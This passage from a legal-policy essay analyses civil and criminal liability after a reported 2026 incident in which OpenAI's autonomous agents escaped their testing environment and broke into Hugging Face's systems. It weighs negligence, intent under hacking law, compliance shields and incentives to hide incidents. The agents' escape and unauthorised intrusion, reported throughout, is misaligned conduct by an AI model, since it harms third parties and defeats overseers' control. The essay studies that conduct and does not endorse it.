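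The expected harm was then $105 million, and a court could easily find OpenAI negligent for not spending $20 million to prevent it. But the court would award Hugging Face only the $5 million it lost, leaving OpenAI $15 million better off than if it had been careful. Near-miss damages would add the other $100 million, but only if a court were willing to put a dollar figure on the disaster that did not happen.

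A plaintiff claiming negligence must also show that the harm was foreseeable. Minnesota Lawyer's *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?* (2026) suggests that this will become easier as such incidents become more common. California calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", while OpenAI, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), has called it a "warning shot". A company can plausibly claim that the first such attack surprised it, but after July every frontier developer had been warned.

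The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that OpenAI also argues the state has singled it out over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. That argument could hurt OpenAI in a negligence case, because a problem that the whole industry has identified is one that OpenAI should have foreseen. However, a court may be more likely to consider OpenAI's precautions reasonable if its competitors take the same ones.

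Under liability law, a wrongdoer pays no damages if the victim doesn't sue. A non-profit called Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology has sued OpenAI over the breach, but Business Today's *OpenAI faces lawsuit over Hugging Face system breach incident* reports that Hugging Face is not involved in the suit and worked with OpenAI to resolve it. A company may have good commercial reasons not to sue a developer it wants to work with, even if the public would benefit from the case.

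The plaintiffs suing OpenAI want court orders more than damages. The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face* reports that the non-profit wants a court to bar OpenAI's agents from entering other people's systems without permission. Florida's attorney general has also sued, and National Law Review's *OpenAI Sued for AI Agent Hacks* reports that he wants to stop the company from developing new models without safeguards approved by a third party. If a judge granted that, a civil court would be imposing something close to a licensing rule, though only on one company.

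California also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and pay civil penalties. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* gives the penalty as $2,500 per violation for each defendant, so the total depends almost entirely on what the court counts as a violation. OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If the court counted 80 of these incidents as one violation each, the two named defendants would owe $400,000 in total. If it instead counted every user OpenAI had misled about safety, they would owe $5 billion for a million users.

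The main federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, fits the breach poorly because it requires intent. The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) advises that a person who knowingly broke into another organization's systems this way would have committed a crime, but that the question is harder when an autonomous agent does it. Minnesota Lawyer reports that no court has decided how to find intent when a program causes an intrusion that no human intended.

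Schneier asks why prosecutors have not charged OpenAI, and how the breach differs from the Morris worm, an experimental program that spread across the early internet after Robert Morris, a graduate student, released it in 1988. The difference is probably intent. A federal appeals court upheld Morris's conviction because he had meant his program to enter other people's computers, even if he had not meant to damage them. Apparently, nobody at OpenAI meant its agents to enter Hugging Face's computers.

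The same gap may exist in Britain. In *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face*, the London law firm Mishcon de Reya asks whether it should be an offence to negligently or recklessly release a system that can do real harm online. A better offence for this case would be testing a model with dangerous hacking skills without the safeguards the law requires. Prosecutors would have to prove that the model had those skills, that the safeguards were missing, and that the people responsible knew of the danger or recklessly ignored it. They would not have to prove that anyone wanted a break-in or that Hugging Face lost anything.

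Proving recklessness would be the hardest part. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had escaped their testing environment. Managers who ignored the signs may have been reckless, while managers who missed them were at most negligent. A civil court can hold the company responsible in either case, but a criminal court should imprison somebody only for ignoring the signs.

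Some of the 80 losses of control may have hurt nobody and broken no rule. Developers would owe nothing for these under liability law, and an offence based on missing safeguards would not cover a developer that had every safeguard the law required. Yet an agent that escapes despite all the required safeguards is the best evidence that those safeguards are inadequate. Officials can learn of these escapes only if the law requires developers to look for incidents and report them. According to the complaint, OpenAI itself learned of the July attack from Hugging Face.

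### Whether compliance should be a defence

A developer that has obeyed every safety rule may still cause an accident. Compliance should be a complete defense to criminal charges if the developer was honest with the regulator, because a state that has approved a release cannot fairly imprison someone for it.

Damages under strict liability are a price, so a defendant owes them even if the activity was lawful. Under negligence, compliance with the rules is relevant but need not be decisive. Van der Merwe and colleagues describe this as the usual American position, and they warn that letting compliance rule out liability entirely would discourage developers from doing more than the rules require.

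Suppose the rules require $100 million of testing, and a developer knows of one more test, costing $10 million, that would reduce the expected harm by $30 million. A developer that must pay for accidents would expect to save $20 million on balance by running the test, but one whose compliance with the rules shields it from liability would save nothing.

Supporters of a shield can reply that uncertain liability also has drawbacks. *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, from the AI policy newsletter Hyperdimensional, proposes freeing a company from liability if it meets the best practices of an industry or standards body. Under this compromise, a startup could reject the standards, rely on its own methods and insure against the remaining risk. Part of the reasoning is that managers tend to set aside catastrophic risks, so liability alone does little to prevent them, and technical standards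 could help.

A shield is easiest to defend where the standard is well tested and covers most of the risk, as it may for some medical software. It is hard to defend for frontier AI while nobody knows which precautions are sufficient, because it would weaken developers' incentive to look for better ones when that search matters most. Lawmakers should be more willing to grant a shield if evidence shows that standards reliably prevent accidents.

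### Whether the threat of prosecution dries up evidence

Plaintiffs in civil suits need records of what a developer knew. Van der Merwe and colleagues warn that fear of negligence claims may already discourage companies from investigating their models' risks, since a plaintiff could later use a written warning against them. They suggest requiring companies to investigate and document the risks, treating such documents as evidence of care, or using strict liability for some risks. Under strict liability, a plaintiff doesn't have to prove fault, so a company gains less by not knowing about a risk.

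California and OpenAI are in a dispute over records even without a criminal case. CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) reports that the state accuses OpenAI of stonewalling its investigators. In its complaint, the state describes the company's responses as mostly public information and redacted messages. OpenAI says it has published detailed technical and independent reports and will continue to work with the attorney general.

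A company may hide an accident because it expects reporting to cost more. Suppose an agent does $5 million of damage, and the victim has a 20 percent chance of discovering who was responsible. If the company reports the accident, it pays $5 million. If it stays silent, it expects to pay $1 million. A $3 million penalty for concealment, the most that Illinois allows for one violation, raises the expected cost of silence to only $1.6 million. The penalty would have to exceed $20 million for reporting to be cheaper.

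Criminal liability can also make it harder for victims to learn what happened, because individuals can lose more than their employers. In the United States, a witness may refuse to answer questions in a civil suit if the answers could help convict her. A civil jury may hold her silence against her, but the victims still don't learn what she knows. Judges also sometimes pause a civil suit until a related prosecution ends. Companies do not have the same right to silence, so a court can still demand their records.

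Prosecution can also produce evidence. Police with a warrant can search an office, which a private plaintiff cannot do, and a conviction may settle facts that victims would otherwise have to prove again. A legislature can keep much of this benefit while protecting engineers who report accidents. It can bar prosecutors from using an engineer's own report against her but let them use any other evidence they find. Victims could still use the report to sue the company, but the engineer would lose little by writing it because her employer would normally pay the damages.
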